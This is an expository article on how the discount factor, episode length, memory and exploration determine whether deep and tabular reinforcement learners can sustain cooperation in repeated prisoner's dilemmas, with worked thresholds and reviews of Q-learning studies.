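# Discount factors, episode length and cooperation among deep reinforcement learners

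## How discounting decides whether cooperation can pay

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network stores what the agent has learned. When several such agents train in one environment, their rewards may conflict. They can then face a social dilemma, in which each agent gains by defecting on the others, yet all do better if all cooperate than if all defect. Pricing programs for rival sellers and simulated foragers that share a patch of food both face such dilemmas.

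Two settings in the training code affect the outcome of such a dilemma. The discount factor, γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 by which the agent multiplies a reward for each step of delay. The episode length is the number of steps before the environment resets. Together they determine how much of the future the agent takes into account. Cooperation between self-interested agents depends on that future, because it is usually worthwhile due to a partner's ability to reciprocate or retaliate later. Yet researchers often choose both numbers for other reasons, such as stable training.

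### Returns, horizons and random endings

At each time step the agent collects a reward, r₀ at the start, then r₁, r₂ and so on. It learns to make its return large, where the return is the sum of these rewards with one more factor of γ for each step of delay:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning*, give the expected value of this sum as the objective of a single agent. They use the same γ in the Markov game, the standard model for several agents, in which the agents' actions jointly change a shared state and each agent may have its own reward function. In Q-learning, one of the best-known methods, the agent estimates the return that follows each action in each state. After every step, it moves the estimate for the action it took toward the reward it just received plus γ times its highest estimate for the next state,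 which is the only place γ appears in the learning rule.

With discount factor γ, an agent that earns 1 at every step forever has a return of 1 + γ + γ² + …, which adds up to 1/(1−γ). This is 2 for γ = 0.5, 10 for γ = 0.9, and 100 for γ = 0.99. Practitioners also call this number the effective horizon, roughly how many steps ahead rewards still count, though it is not a sharp cutoff. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away still counts for 0.366 of an immediate one, and a bit more than a third of the total weight lies beyond the horizon. Economists, who usually write δ for the discount factor, call an agent patient when its discount factor is high, without implying any feeling or trait.

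Discounting changes what an agent should do only where a choice trades earlier reward against later reward. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proves a limiting case in which every episode lasts H steps and the only reward comes at the last step. Every combination of strategies then has an expected return of γᴴ times its probability of success, so discounting multiplies all returns by the same constant and leaves the equilibria unchanged. (An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only its own.) If episodes can end early, discounting no longer scales all returns equally and favours strategies that finish sooner. By the paper's bound, a γ of about 0.9995 is enough to keep this distortion under 0.05 in episodes of up to 100 steps, but 0.99 is far too low to guarantee it. A repeated social dilemma is the opposite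 case, because payoffs arrive in every round and players must choose between more now and more later.

Many models of repeated interaction replace the discount factor with a random ending, where the game continues after each round with probability p and otherwise stops. If the first round is round 0, round t takes place with probability pᵗ. If the agent also discounts future payoffs by γ per round, a payoff in round t has weight pᵗ × γᵗ, or (pγ)ᵗ, so the two numbers act as a single discount factor pγ. With p = 0.9 and γ = 0.9, the product is 0.81 and the effective horizon is a little over five rounds, compared with ten for either number alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry accordingly treats the choice between reading the factor as a discount rate and reading it as a continuation probability as making little mathematical difference. *Interactive Benchmarks*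 (2026), which tests models in a repeated trust game, labels its continuation probabilities by the expected number of rounds, so 0.90 appears as 10 and 0.95 as 20.

The equivalence between discounting and random endings holds for expected returns, but a learner's experience in training differs. Under random endings, the same policy can produce a three-round game one time and a forty-round game the next, which makes its returns noisier. A last round that both players know in advance differs from both cases, because no later round remains in which to carry out a threat.

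### The prisoner's dilemma and the shadow of the future

The simplest social dilemma is the prisoner's dilemma, a game for two players that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher invented in about 1950. Its name comes from a story about two accomplices whom the police question separately. Each can stay silent, which is cooperation with the other, or confess. Axelrod (1984), in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, used the payoffs that have since become customary:

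| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| **Agent defects** | T = 5 | P = 1 |

The entries are the agent's own payoffs, and the partner's are the same with the roles swapped. R is the reward for mutual cooperation, S the sucker's payoff, T the temptation to defect and P the punishment for mutual defection. Defecting gives the agent 5 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects, so it is the better move either way. But if both players follow this reasoning, each gets 1 when they could have had 3 by cooperating. The definition also requires R to exceed the average of T and S, here 3 against 2.5, so that the players cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other.

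Repetition can change the conclusion, because if the same two players may meet again, today's move can influence how the partner behaves tomorrow. The future can then, in Axelrod's words, "cast a shadow back upon the present". The phrase "shadow of the future" comes from Axelrod's book, where one heading advises reformers to enlarge it. Axelrod argues that the next move counts for less than the present one because people value later payoffs less and because the players may never meet again. Axelrod combines both effects into one parameter, w, which corresponds to the product pγ above. From here on, γ stands for that combined number.

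Whether the shadow is long enough depends on the payoffs and on how the partner responds to a defection.

### The threshold for grim trigger

Take the harshest response there is. A player using grim trigger cooperates until its partner defects and from then on defects forever. Suppose both players use it. If the agent goes on cooperating it earns R in every round, for a return of R/(1−γ). If it defects it earns T at once, after which its partner never cooperates again. The best it can then do is to defect as well and collect P in every later round, for a return of T + γP/(1−γ). Cooperating is at least as good when

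R/(1−γ) ≥ T + γP/(1−γ).

Multiplying both sides by (1−γ) gives R ≥ T − γ(T−P), and hence

γ ≥ (T−R)/(T−P).

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold is 2/4, or 1/2. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, calculates the values below, at and above this threshold. At γ = 0.4, cooperating is worth 5.0 and deviating 5.667; at γ = 0.5, both are worth 6.0; and at γ = 0.6, cooperating is worth 7.5 and deviating 6.5. The round in which the agent considers defecting doesn't matter, because its prospects are the same in every round before anyone has defected.

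The formula compares a gain with a loss. Defecting gains an extra T−R = 2 now but loses R−P = 2 in every later round. The discount weights on those later rounds add up to γ + γ² + … = γ/(1−γ). This sum is 1 only when γ = 1/2, so that is where the future loss equals the present gain.

No other strategy can sustain mutual cooperation below this threshold. A player who always defects is sure of at least P in every round, so its partner can't threaten anything worse than permanent mutual defection, which grim trigger already threatens. *Refundable Deposits* (2026) gives the threshold for all prisoner's dilemmas by rescaling the payoffs so that mutual defection yields 0 and defecting on a cooperator yields 1. Mutual cooperation then yields something in between, and players can sustain it only if that payoff is at least 1−γ. With the customary payoffs, it is (3−1)/(5−1) = 1/2, so γ must again be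 at least 1/2.

Changing the payoffs moves the threshold. If T falls from 5 to 4, cooperation is worthwhile from γ = 1/3 upward. In a donation game, the giver loses c and the partner gains a larger benefit b, so the four payoffs are T = b, R = b−c, P = 0 and S = −c, and the threshold is c/b. If b is ten times c, cooperation is worthwhile from γ = 0.1 upward, even for agents that discount the future heavily.

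### Why tit-for-tat needs more patience

Grim trigger is a poor model of most partners because it never cooperates again after a defection. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move. It won both of Axelrod's computer tournaments around 1980, against fourteen other programs in the first and some sixty in the second. It has been the standard example of reciprocity ever since. Its punishment lasts one round if the defector goes back to cooperating.

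That mildness opens up a new way of exploiting it. An agent that faces tit-for-tat can defect, cooperate in the next round while its partner retaliates, then defect again on a partner that has returned to cooperation. The agent collects T and S by turns, for a return of

T + γS + γ²T + γ³S + … = (T + γS)/(1−γ²).

Steady cooperation earns R/(1−γ), as before. Since 1−γ² equals (1−γ)(1+γ), cooperation is at least as good when R(1+γ) ≥ T + γS, which rearranges to

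γ ≥ (T−R)/(R−S).

For the customary payoffs, this threshold is 2/3. In a single cycle, the agent gains 2 now and loses 3 one round later, which increases its discounted return whenever 3γ is less than 2.

The table compares the three courses of action against a tit-for-tat partner. The columns for steady cooperation and permanent defection also apply to a grim-trigger partner.

| γ | Always cooperate | Always defect | Alternate, defecting first |
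|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.29 | 5.43 | 5.49 |
| 0.4 | 5.00 | 5.67 | 5.95 |
| 0.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.67 |
| 0.6 | 7.50 | 6.50 | 7.81 |
| 2/3 | 9.00 | 7.00 | 9.00 |
| 0.8 | 15.00 | 9.00 | 13.89 |
| 0.9 | 30.00 | 14.00 | 26.32 |

(Axelrod's book prints 6.2 for alternating at 0.3, but the formula gives 5.5.) In the row for 0.6, permanent defection already scores less than cooperation, so a designer who had checked only the grim-trigger condition would expect cooperation to hold. It does not hold against tit-for-tat, because alternating still scores more than cooperating.

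Axelrod observes that tit-for-tat remembers only one move, so any pattern worth using against it repeats within two. A longer pattern therefore cannot beat all three strategies. Garrido-Merchán reaches the same conclusion by treating the game as a reinforcement learning problem. Once the partner's strategy is fixed, the agent faces a single-agent problem with two states, one where the partner is about to cooperate and one where it is about to defect. At γ = 0.6, the standard solution method assigns these states values of 7.8125 and 4.6875, and the best policy it finds is to defect in the first state and cooperate in the second. A Q-learner that trains long enough against a fixed tit-for-tat partner should learn to always defect when γ is below 1/4, to alternate when γ is between 1/4 and 2/3, and to always cooperate when γ is above 2/3.

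How patient a partner has to be thus depends on how severely the strategy punishes defection. Tit-for-tat is stable against every alternative only when γ is at least the larger of (T−R)/(T−P) and (T−R)/(R−S). Both expressions equal c/b in the donation game, so the gap between grim trigger and tit-for-tat under Axelrod's payoffs need not appear under others. Win-stay, lose-shift, which cooperates after both players made the same move and defects otherwise, has its own threshold.

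These calculations assume that players never make errors, but learning agents take some actions at random in order to explore. Between two grim-trigger players, a single exploratory defection ends cooperation for good. Tit-for-tat does better for a while, but one such defection starts a long chain of alternating retaliation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that in a long game between two copies of tit-for-tat with any regular chance of error below one half, the average payoff approaches that of two players who move at random. With the customary payoffs, that is 2.25 per round instead of 3. A γ above the threshold therefore does not protect cooperation while exploration continues, and a pair's performance in training also depends on how quickly its strategies recover from errors.

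### What the folk theorem promises

Grim trigger and tit-for-tat are two of an unlimited number of strategies. The folk theorem describes what repeated play can support in general. It got its name because game theorists knew a version of it long before anyone published one. The older results either used threats that a player might not want to carry out or assumed no discounting. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved the theorem for players who discount.

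A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff the other players can hold it to when it responds as well as it can. In the prisoner's dilemma, this is P = 1. A pair of average payoffs is feasible if the players can produce it by mixing the game's four outcomes in some proportion. The theorem for two players is that every feasible pair in which both get more than their minimax payoff is the outcome of some perfect equilibrium, as long as γ is close enough to 1. In a perfect equilibrium, the strategies remain best replies to each other after any history, including one in which a player has just deviated. With three or more players, the theorem needs an extra condition on the range of feasible payoffs.

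The proof constructs strategies in which the players follow an agreed sequence of moves that yields the desired average payoffs. If either player departs from the sequence, each switches for a set number of rounds to moves that hold the other to its minimax payoff, and then both return to the sequence. If either deviates during the punishment, the punishment starts again. The discount factor must be high enough that the rewards after the punishment make it worth completing.

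Grim trigger is subgame perfect, but tit-for-tat generally is not. After a defection, two grim-trigger players defect forever. Neither can do better while the other defects, so a self-interested player would carry out the threat. A tit-for-tat player whose partner has defected once would often do better to overlook it than to start a round of mutual retaliation.

The theorem allows a very wide range of outcomes. Garrido-Merchán's examples for the usual payoffs include both players averaging 3, and either player averaging 4.3 while the other averages 1.01. An average of 4.9 against 1.01 is impossible only because no mixture of the four outcomes produces it. Permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium at every value of γ, since a player whose partner always defects can do no better than defect.

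Different degrees of cooperation can become possible at different discount factors. Fudenberg and Maskin give a prisoner's dilemma in which permanent defection is the only equilibrium below γ = 1/2 and many others appear at 1/2. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, however, some cooperation is possible at a lower γ. Suppose the players take turns defecting while the other cooperates, and any departure from the pattern leads to permanent defection. The player due to cooperate can expect 5γ/(1−γ²) if it does so and 1/(1−γ) if it defects, so cooperating is at least as good when γ ≥ 1/4. Between 1/4 and 1/2, a pair of agents can therefore sustain an arrangement worth up to 2.5 a round on average, which is better than mutual defection but worse than full cooperation. An experimenter who counts cooperative moves would record a rate of 50 percent and might well mistake it for a failure to converge.

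### What a learner will find is another question

The folk theorem describes which outcomes can be equilibria, but not how two agents that start with random behaviour would arrive at one equilibrium rather than another. Axelrod similarly writes in the book's opening chapter that a good chance of meeting again is necessary for cooperation to develop, but not sufficient. Garrido-Merchán argues that reporting that agents reached an equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma "conveys almost nothing", because nearly every outcome qualifies.

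Each threshold above takes the partner's strategy as given. Cooperation is worthwhile at γ = 0.6 if the partner already plays grim trigger, but two untrained agents do not start with that strategy. Each must learn from its own rewards that defecting now lowers them later, and this is true only to the extent that the other has already learned to retaliate. As each agent improves, it changes the problem that the other is trying to solve, which Du and colleagues count among the central obstacles of multi-agent learning. They also point out that games with mixed motives contain many equilibria that are worse for everyone than the best available one.

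Garrido-Merchán argues that someone who finds defection at γ = 0.4 and cooperation at γ = 0.6 has measured the threshold of 1/2, not a property of the learning algorithm. This is right about the defection but not the cooperation. Below the threshold, steady mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, so we learn nothing about an algorithm from its failure to cooperate. Above the threshold, cooperation and defection are both equilibria, so we learn which one the algorithm selects. Cooperation at 0.6 would be especially informative because tit-for-tat is not yet an equilibrium there, so the agents must either have learned a harsher form of reciprocity or not be playing best responses.

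Behaviour need not improve steadily as the horizon grows. *Interactive Benchmarks* varied the expected length of its trust game from 3.3 to 20 rounds. For most models, the average score per round peaked at about 13 rounds, where cooperation was also near its highest. Longer games helped some models and hurt others. In the theory, a higher γ only makes cooperation easier to sustain, so the decline must come from how the models play, not from their incentives.

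### Why the partner needs a memory

An agent can retaliate only if it has some record of what happened. In a repeated matrix game, the players face the same payoff table every round and nothing else in the environment changes, so an agent that acts without information about earlier rounds has no such record. Its policy is a fixed probability of cooperating, q.

Consider the choice of an agent that faces such a partner. Whatever it does now, the partner will cooperate with probability q in the next round and in all rounds after that. The entire discounted future is the same after cooperation as after defection, so it drops out of the comparison, and only the present payoffs remain. The advantage of defecting is

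q(T−R) + (1−q)(P−S) = 2q + (1−q) = 1 + q,

which is positive for every q. The discount factor does not appear in it. An agent with γ = 0.999 has exactly as much reason to defect as one with γ = 0. If neither player's policy depends on the past, the argument applies to both, and mutual defection is the only equilibrium.

An agent has a reason to cooperate only if its partner's policy responds to past rounds. Against a partner with no memory, even an agent that remembers every round does best to defect. For both agents to have a reason to cooperate, both policies must respond to the past, but this takes very little memory. Tit-for-tat needs only the partner's last move, and grim trigger needs only a single bit that records whether anyone has defected. Experimenters usually provide this memory either by giving each agent the previous round's moves as its current state, which makes four states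 in the prisoner's dilemma, or by using a recurrent network, whose internal activity carries over from one step to the next.

Garrido-Merchán warns that when one algorithm uses a recurrent network and another uses a network that receives only the current input, a difference in cooperation may be due more to the networks than to the learning rules. Raising γ does not test patience in an agent without memory. The distinction between agents with and without memory is less sharp in richer environments, where the current state may contain evidence of the past. An agent with no memory of its own can still infer something about earlier behaviour from a stripped orchard or a partner standing in the wrong place.

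### From steps to encounters

The thresholds of 1/2 and 2/3 apply to the discount factor between consecutive rounds of the dilemma. In a matrix game each round is one step, so this is the γ in the training code. In most other environments, agents spend many steps moving, collecting things or waiting between encounters, and the code discounts at every step. If encounters are k steps apart, the discount factor from one encounter to the next is γᵏ.

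With γ = 0.99 and encounters 50 steps apart, the discount factor from one encounter to the next is 0.99⁵⁰ = 0.605, which is above the threshold for grim trigger but below the one for tit-for-tat. At 69 steps the factor falls just below 1/2, and under the usual payoffs no threat of retaliation, however harsh, can then make steady cooperation worthwhile. The next table gives the longest gap, in whole steps, at which each threshold is still met.

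| γ per step | Effective horizon | Longest gap for grim trigger | Longest gap for tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 6 | 3 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 13 | 7 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 68 | 40 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 692 | 405 |

As a rule of thumb, partners must meet again within about two thirds of the effective horizon for grim trigger to work, and within about two fifths of it for tit-for-tat. If the effective horizon is 100 steps and encounters are 80 steps apart, only one future encounter falls within the horizon, which is too few for either strategy to work.

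Axelrod made the same point about people. The discount parameter applies per move rather than per year, so two parties who care little about payoffs two years away can still sustain cooperation if they deal with each other often. He therefore advised breaking a large transaction into many small ones, as when a disarmament treaty proceeds in stages or a buyer pays for a big order delivery by delivery. A designer of a multi-agent environment can likewise adjust both the discount factor and the frequency of encounters. Shrinking the map so that agents meet more often may help cooperation as much as raising γ from, for example, 0.99 to 0.999.

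The chance of losing the partner lowers the discount factor per encounter further. If the agents meet every 50 steps at γ = 0.99, and after each encounter there is a one-in-five chance that they never meet again, the discount factor per encounter is 0.8 × 0.605 = 0.484, which is below 1/2. Random variation in the gaps between encounters raises it. Suppose the next encounter is equally likely to come after 1 step or after 99. The average gap is still 50, but the average discount factor is 0.68 instead of 0.605, because the loss from discounting grows less than proportionally with the length of the gap. This increase is enough to lift the discount factor above the threshold for tit-for-tat.

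The conversion assumes that the dilemma's payoffs arrive only at the encounters. Rewards between encounters don't affect the comparison if the agent would collect them anyway, since they add the same amount to both sides. The conversion fails when cooperating or defecting changes what happens between encounters, for example when an attack takes time that the agent could have spent gathering food, or when a cooperative act yields its reward gradually over the next hundred steps. Then γ discounts the immediate gain as well as the later loss, and one has to write out the rewards step by step to see which it shrinks more.

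## Q-learners with one round of memory in the prisoner's dilemma

The thresholds can be compared directly with what Q-learners learn in a repeated matrix game, because the γ in their training code discounts rewards from one round to the next.

### What the agent learns

With one round of memory, the agent's current state is the last pair of moves, CC, CD, DC or DD, where its own move comes first. It can cooperate or defect in each state, so everything it knows about the game fits in a table of eight estimates. If Q(s, a) is the estimated return from action a in state s, the agent updates one entry after each round:

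Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the payoff the agent just received, s′ is the new state, and max Q(s′, ·) is the higher of the two estimates for that state. The learning rate α, or step size, is the fraction of the correction that the agent applies.

This rule uses the agent's own estimate of the next state's value in place of the rewards still to come, which is known as bootstrapping. The agent therefore learns about retaliation in stages. Suppose both players have just cooperated (state CC) and the agent defects. It collects T, and the new state is DC. If the partner then punishes, the agent earns little and its estimates for DC fall. Its estimate for defecting from CC reflects the lower value of DC only after it defects from CC again.

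The agent usually takes the action with the higher estimate, but with a small probability ε it picks an action at random. Its strategy is its preferred action in each of the four states, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible strategies.

### A test for stability

To test whether two learners can settle on a given strategy, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, assume that both already follow it and calculate the eight values that would result. If the strategy's own action has the strictly higher value in all four states, the pair is stable, and learning corrects any small disturbance to the estimates. If the other action has the higher value in any state, the learners cannot settle on that strategy.

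The proof uses the fact that a small enough disturbance does not change which action has the higher estimate, so both agents keep acting as before. Each then faces a partner with fixed behaviour, which is an ordinary single-agent problem where Q-learning shrinks its errors. The result assumes a small learning rate and some exploration. The same test applies to actor-critic learners, which use value estimates to adjust a policy directly.

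The test covers states that the players would never reach without an accident. That makes it about as strict as the perfect equilibrium of the folk theorem. When exploration is rare, three strategies can pass in the donation game:

- Always defect passes at every γ.
- Grim trigger passes when γ > c/b.
- Win-stay, lose-shift passes when γ > c/(b−c).

If b = 3 and c = 1, the payoffs are T = 3, R = 2, P = 0 and S = −1. With one round of memory, grim trigger cooperates after CC and defects after any other outcome. After CC, cooperating is better when γ > 1/3, the threshold already derived for this strategy. In the other three states the partner will defect, so cooperating would lower the agent's payoff by 1.

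Win-stay, lose-shift punishes for a single round. If the agent defects on a cooperating partner, the two moves differ, so both players defect in the next round. Those moves match, so both then cooperate again. The two courses of action yield:

Cooperate throughout: 2 + 2γ + 2γ² + 2γ³ + …

Defect once: 3 + 0γ + 2γ² + 2γ³ + …

Everything from the third round on is identical. The difference is 2γ − 1, so cooperation is better when γ > 1/2. In general the agent gains T−R now and loses R−P one round later, and Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, accordingly state the condition as

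γ > (T−R)/(R−P).

With the customary payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the right-hand side is 2/2 = 1, and γ must be below 1. However patient the agents are, each does slightly better by defecting once, accepting one round of punishment and returning to cooperation. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.999 therefore cannot make win-stay, lose-shift stable with these payoffs, but lowering T from 5 to 4 reduces the threshold to 1/2. A failure to find this strategy in a classic version of the game may be due more to the payoffs than to the learners.

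### Why tit-for-tat fails the test

Two tit-for-tat players who start by cooperating never defect, and neither gains by deviating when γ exceeds c/b. After a partner defects, however, tit-for-tat is no longer the best response. An agent that cooperates with a tit-for-tat partner gives up c now and receives b in the next round, because the partner copies the move. Cooperating is therefore worth γb − c more than defecting, whatever happened in the previous round. With b = 3, c = 1 and γ = 0.9, the difference is 1.7, so the agent does better to cooperate even when the partner has just defected, although tit-for-tat requires it to defect.

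Exploration occasionally takes the agents into these states, and their estimates there gradually shift toward cooperation. An agent that cooperates in all four states is no longer playing tit-for-tat, and its partner can exploit it without retaliation. When the discount factor is below c/b, the same exchange lowers the agent's discounted payoff in every state, and the agent learns to always defect. The tit-for-tat thresholds in the previous section remain correct for a player considering whether to break off mutual cooperation, but they do not guarantee that the player will want to retaliate.

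Tit-for-tat did appear when Geng and colleagues trained agents to choose among 100 ready-made strategies by their long-run average payoffs, with b = 5 and c = 1. The population first moved to always defect, then to tit-for-tat, and then to a generous version that forgives about a quarter of defections. It ended in a cycle that included generous tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation, and the rate of cooperation stayed close to 1 throughout the cycle.

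### Why grim trigger breaks down at high γ

Exploration also sets an upper limit on γ for grim trigger. After a defection, two grim-trigger learners keep defecting until both randomly cooperate in the same round. An agent can make mutual cooperation more likely by cooperating on purpose.

Let ε be 0.01. Half of the random picks are cooperative, so the partner cooperates by accident in one round out of 200. If the agent cooperates in that round too, the state becomes CC and mutual cooperation resumes until the partner's next accidental defection, 200 rounds later on average. (The agent's own future accidents do not count, because the update always uses its best next action.) With b = 3 and c = 1, each attempt lowers the agent's payoff by 1, and a success yields about 2 × 200 = 400 before discounting. An attempt has a 1 in 200 chance of success, so its expected gain is about 2, which exceeds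 the loss of 1. An agent patient enough to count most of those 200 rounds therefore earns more by continuing to offer cooperation than by always defecting.

The table gives the limits for b = 3 and c = 1, calculated from the formulas of Geng and colleagues.

| Exploration rate ε | Grim trigger stable for γ between | Win-stay, lose-shift stable for γ above |
|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 0.333 and 1 | 0.500 |
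| 0.01 | 0.338 and 0.995 | 0.513 |
| 0.05 | 0.360 and 0.979 | 0.569 |
| 0.10 | 0.390 and 0.966 | 0.654 |
| 0.20 | 0.463 and 0.962 | 0.893 |

At ε = 0.01, the upper limit corresponds to an effective horizon of about 200 rounds, which is how long cooperation lasts on average once it is restored. Win-stay, lose-shift has no upper limit because it restores cooperation two rounds after an accidental defection, but it tolerates less exploration.

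Geng and colleagues simulated two learners with separate Q-tables playing a donation game with b = 5, c = 1 and γ = 0.999. The initial Q-values favoured defection in every state, and the exploration rate ε fell from 1 to 0.01. On average over 100 runs, the learners moved from always defect to win-stay, lose-shift. With these payoffs and ε = 0.01, grim trigger is sustainable only for γ below about 0.985, so win-stay, lose-shift was the only cooperative strategy the learners could keep.

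### From defection to cooperation

Bertrand and colleagues prove that Q-learners that begin by defecting can learn to cooperate in self-play, where both players act from one shared Q-table. Stability alone does not explain this, because always defect is stable at every γ. In their game, the payoffs depend on a number g between 1 and 2, with T = 2+g, R = 2g, P = 2 and S = g. At g = 1.8, T = 3.8, R = 3.6, P = 2 and S = 1.8. Defecting against a cooperator gains only 0.2, while a round of mutual defection gives each player 1.6 less than a round of mutual cooperation. The threshold for win-stay, lose-shift is therefore 0.2/1.6 = 1/8, far below the γ of 0.6 in their main experiments.

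Their first theorem covers two learners that never explore. Both start from mutual defection and prefer defection in every state, but their estimates are optimistic, meaning higher than the returns they will get. With g = 1.8 and γ = 0.6, the estimate for cooperating after DD must start between 5 and 6.5, and the estimate for cooperating after CC between 6.5 and 9. The estimate for defecting after DD must also start below the estimate for cooperating after CC. Learning then goes through three phases.

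1. Both players defect and earn 2 per round. The estimate for defecting after DD sinks toward its true value, 2/(1−0.6) = 5. On the way it drops below the estimate for cooperating, and the players switch to cooperation in that state.
2. They now cooperate after DD but still defect after CC, so they alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. The estimate for defecting after CC sinks toward 6.5, the value of this alternation, and drops below the estimate for cooperating.
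3. They cooperate after both CC and DD and stay in CC. The estimate for cooperating there rises toward 3.6/(1−0.6) = 9.

The resulting strategy is win-stay, lose-shift, but the players did not learn the retaliation it includes. Two copies that share a Q-table and never explore always make the same move, so the states CD and DC, in which one player cooperated and the other defected, never occur. The players defect in these states only because they preferred defection in every state at the start.

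A second theorem covers learners that explore. If ε and the step size α are small enough, the learners reach either the alternating strategy of the second phase or win-stay, lose-shift with a probability as close to 1 as desired. The time they need is proportional to 1/α. The proof bounds the number of random moves to show that the estimates stay close to the path they would follow without exploration.

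Bertrand and colleagues then ran the learners 100 times for each of many combinations of α and ε, with 2,000 rounds per run. Cooperation was most frequent when both were small. A large step size α makes each estimate depend mostly on the last few rounds, so a few random moves can reverse a preference. At ε = 0.2 no run reached cooperation. A likely reason is that frequent random moves stopped the agents from learning win-stay, lose-shift, even though it would still have been worth keeping once learned. The paper instead says that the strategy is no longer a stable point at this ε, but by the paper's own formula it remains a fixed point at γ = 0.6 and g = 1.8 until ε, the probability of taking the action with the lower estimate, reaches about 0.26.

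The researchers also trained a deep Q-network, which replaces the table with a neural network, in this case one with 32 hidden units. The network first played against a random opponent, which taught it to defect, and then against itself for 10,000 iterations while exploration fell from 0.5 to 0.01. The paper gives γ as 0.6 for all experiments but lists 0.8 among this network's settings. Both values are well above 1/8. In five runs the network learned win-stay, lose-shift by a different route from the table. It began to cooperate in the state CD, then in DD and CC. Unlike the players in the first theorem, it had to learn to retaliate, and it returned to defecting in CD only around iteration 6,000.

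Self-play is a strong assumption because the players share a table and so change strategy at the same moment. Bertrand and colleagues cite simulations by Wolfram Barfuss and Janusz Meylahn in which separate learners switched between strategies but played win-stay, lose-shift most of the time. Geng and colleagues also used learners with separate tables.

Bertrand and colleagues found that small steps, which average out random moves, help cooperation, while Geng and colleagues found that random variation helps learners escape from defection. Geng and colleagues measured this effect in a stag hunt, a game in which mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria of a single round. Learners that averaged over fewer rounds per update escaped sooner. The findings differ because the learners start with different estimates. Optimistic learners move toward cooperation without noise, so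 noise can only disrupt them. Learners that start with settled estimates in favour of defection need a run of unusual outcomes to leave it.

### Why a longer horizon is harder to learn

In theory, a higher γ strengthens the case for cooperation, and the difference 2γ − 1 grows with γ. But the difference never exceeds 1, while the total value of cooperation grows without limit as γ approaches 1. The next table compares the two quantities for b = 3 and c = 1, against a partner that plays win-stay, lose-shift.

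| γ | Always cooperate | Defect once, then cooperate again | Loss from defecting | Loss as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.6 | 5 | 4.8 | 0.2 | 4% |
| 0.75 | 8 | 7.5 | 0.5 | 6.25% |
| 0.9 | 20 | 19.2 | 0.8 | 4% |
| 0.99 | 200 | 199.02 | 0.98 | 0.49% |
| 0.999 | 2,000 | 1,999.002 | 0.998 | 0.05% |

At γ = 0.9 the agent has to distinguish a value of 20 from one of 19.2, and at γ = 0.99 it has to distinguish 200 from 199.02. The relative difference is largest at γ = 0.75 and shrinks as the horizon lengthens further.

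Cooperation is hard to learn against win-stay, lose-shift because the punishment for defecting is mild, which also lets the strategy recover from accidents. An agent that defects once loses a single round of cooperation, however many rounds it looks ahead. Against grim trigger, it loses all future cooperation, and at γ = 0.99 that loss is 197 out of 200.

How much this matters depends on how the agent stores its estimates. A table has a separate entry for each action, so two entries can differ by 0.98 whether the values are near 200 or near 2. The main drawback of a high γ is then slower learning, because errors take longer to die out. A neural network computes all the estimates from the same weights, so its errors tend to grow with the size of the values. A 1 percent error in a value of 200 is 2, about twice the difference that should decide the agent's choice. Errors that affect both actions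 equally don't change the choice, but the two actions lead to different states, whose estimates may be wrong in different directions.

Jiang, Kulesza, Singh and Lewis (2015) found in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* that a single agent planning with a model estimated from limited data can do better if it uses a lower γ than the one used to judge its performance. A lower γ shortens the planning horizon, which leaves fewer policies that could look optimal by chance. The best γ rises as the data improve. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020) proved in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* that, for several learning methods, lowering γ is equivalent to adding a penalty term to the training objective. Statisticians use such penalties, called regularization, to stop a model from fitting noise.

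In a single-agent task, lowering γ a little usually makes the policy a little more short-sighted. In a social dilemma, it can also take γ below a threshold where agents no longer have a reason to cooperate. For the game in the table, a designer worried about estimation error could reasonably reduce γ from 0.99 to 0.8, but reducing it to 0.45 would rule out win-stay, lose-shift and leave grim trigger as the only stable cooperative strategy. Below 1/3, agents could learn only to defect. With b = 2.2 and c = 1, the threshold for win-stay, lose-shift is already 0.83, which leaves much less room to lower γ.

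### What happened when researchers varied γ

Early experiments gave inconsistent results. In *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Sandholm and Crites (1996) trained Q-learners against tit-for-tat and against each other. All of them learned to play optimally against tit-for-tat, but pairs of learners had much more trouble because each faced an opponent whose play kept changing. Agents with longer memories, lookup tables rather than recurrent networks, and longer exploration did best.

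Vassiliades, Cleanthous and Christodoulou (2009), in *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning with Spiking and Non-Spiking Agents in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found more cooperation with a high discount factor and a mixture of positive and negative payoffs. In an extended study two years later, they recommended a low discount factor, combined with a high learning rate and a suitable exploration schedule. By then they had also added a reward transformation. Because these settings changed together, comparing the two studies does not isolate the effect of the discount factor.

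The role of negative payoffs in the 2009 result fits the theorem on optimistic estimates. Adding the same constant to every payoff leaves all the thresholds unchanged, but it can change whether the learner's initial estimates are optimistic. If the learner's table starts at zero and mutual defection yields a negative payoff, zero is an optimistic estimate, and the learner soon stops defecting. If all payoffs are positive, an initial estimate of zero is pessimistic.

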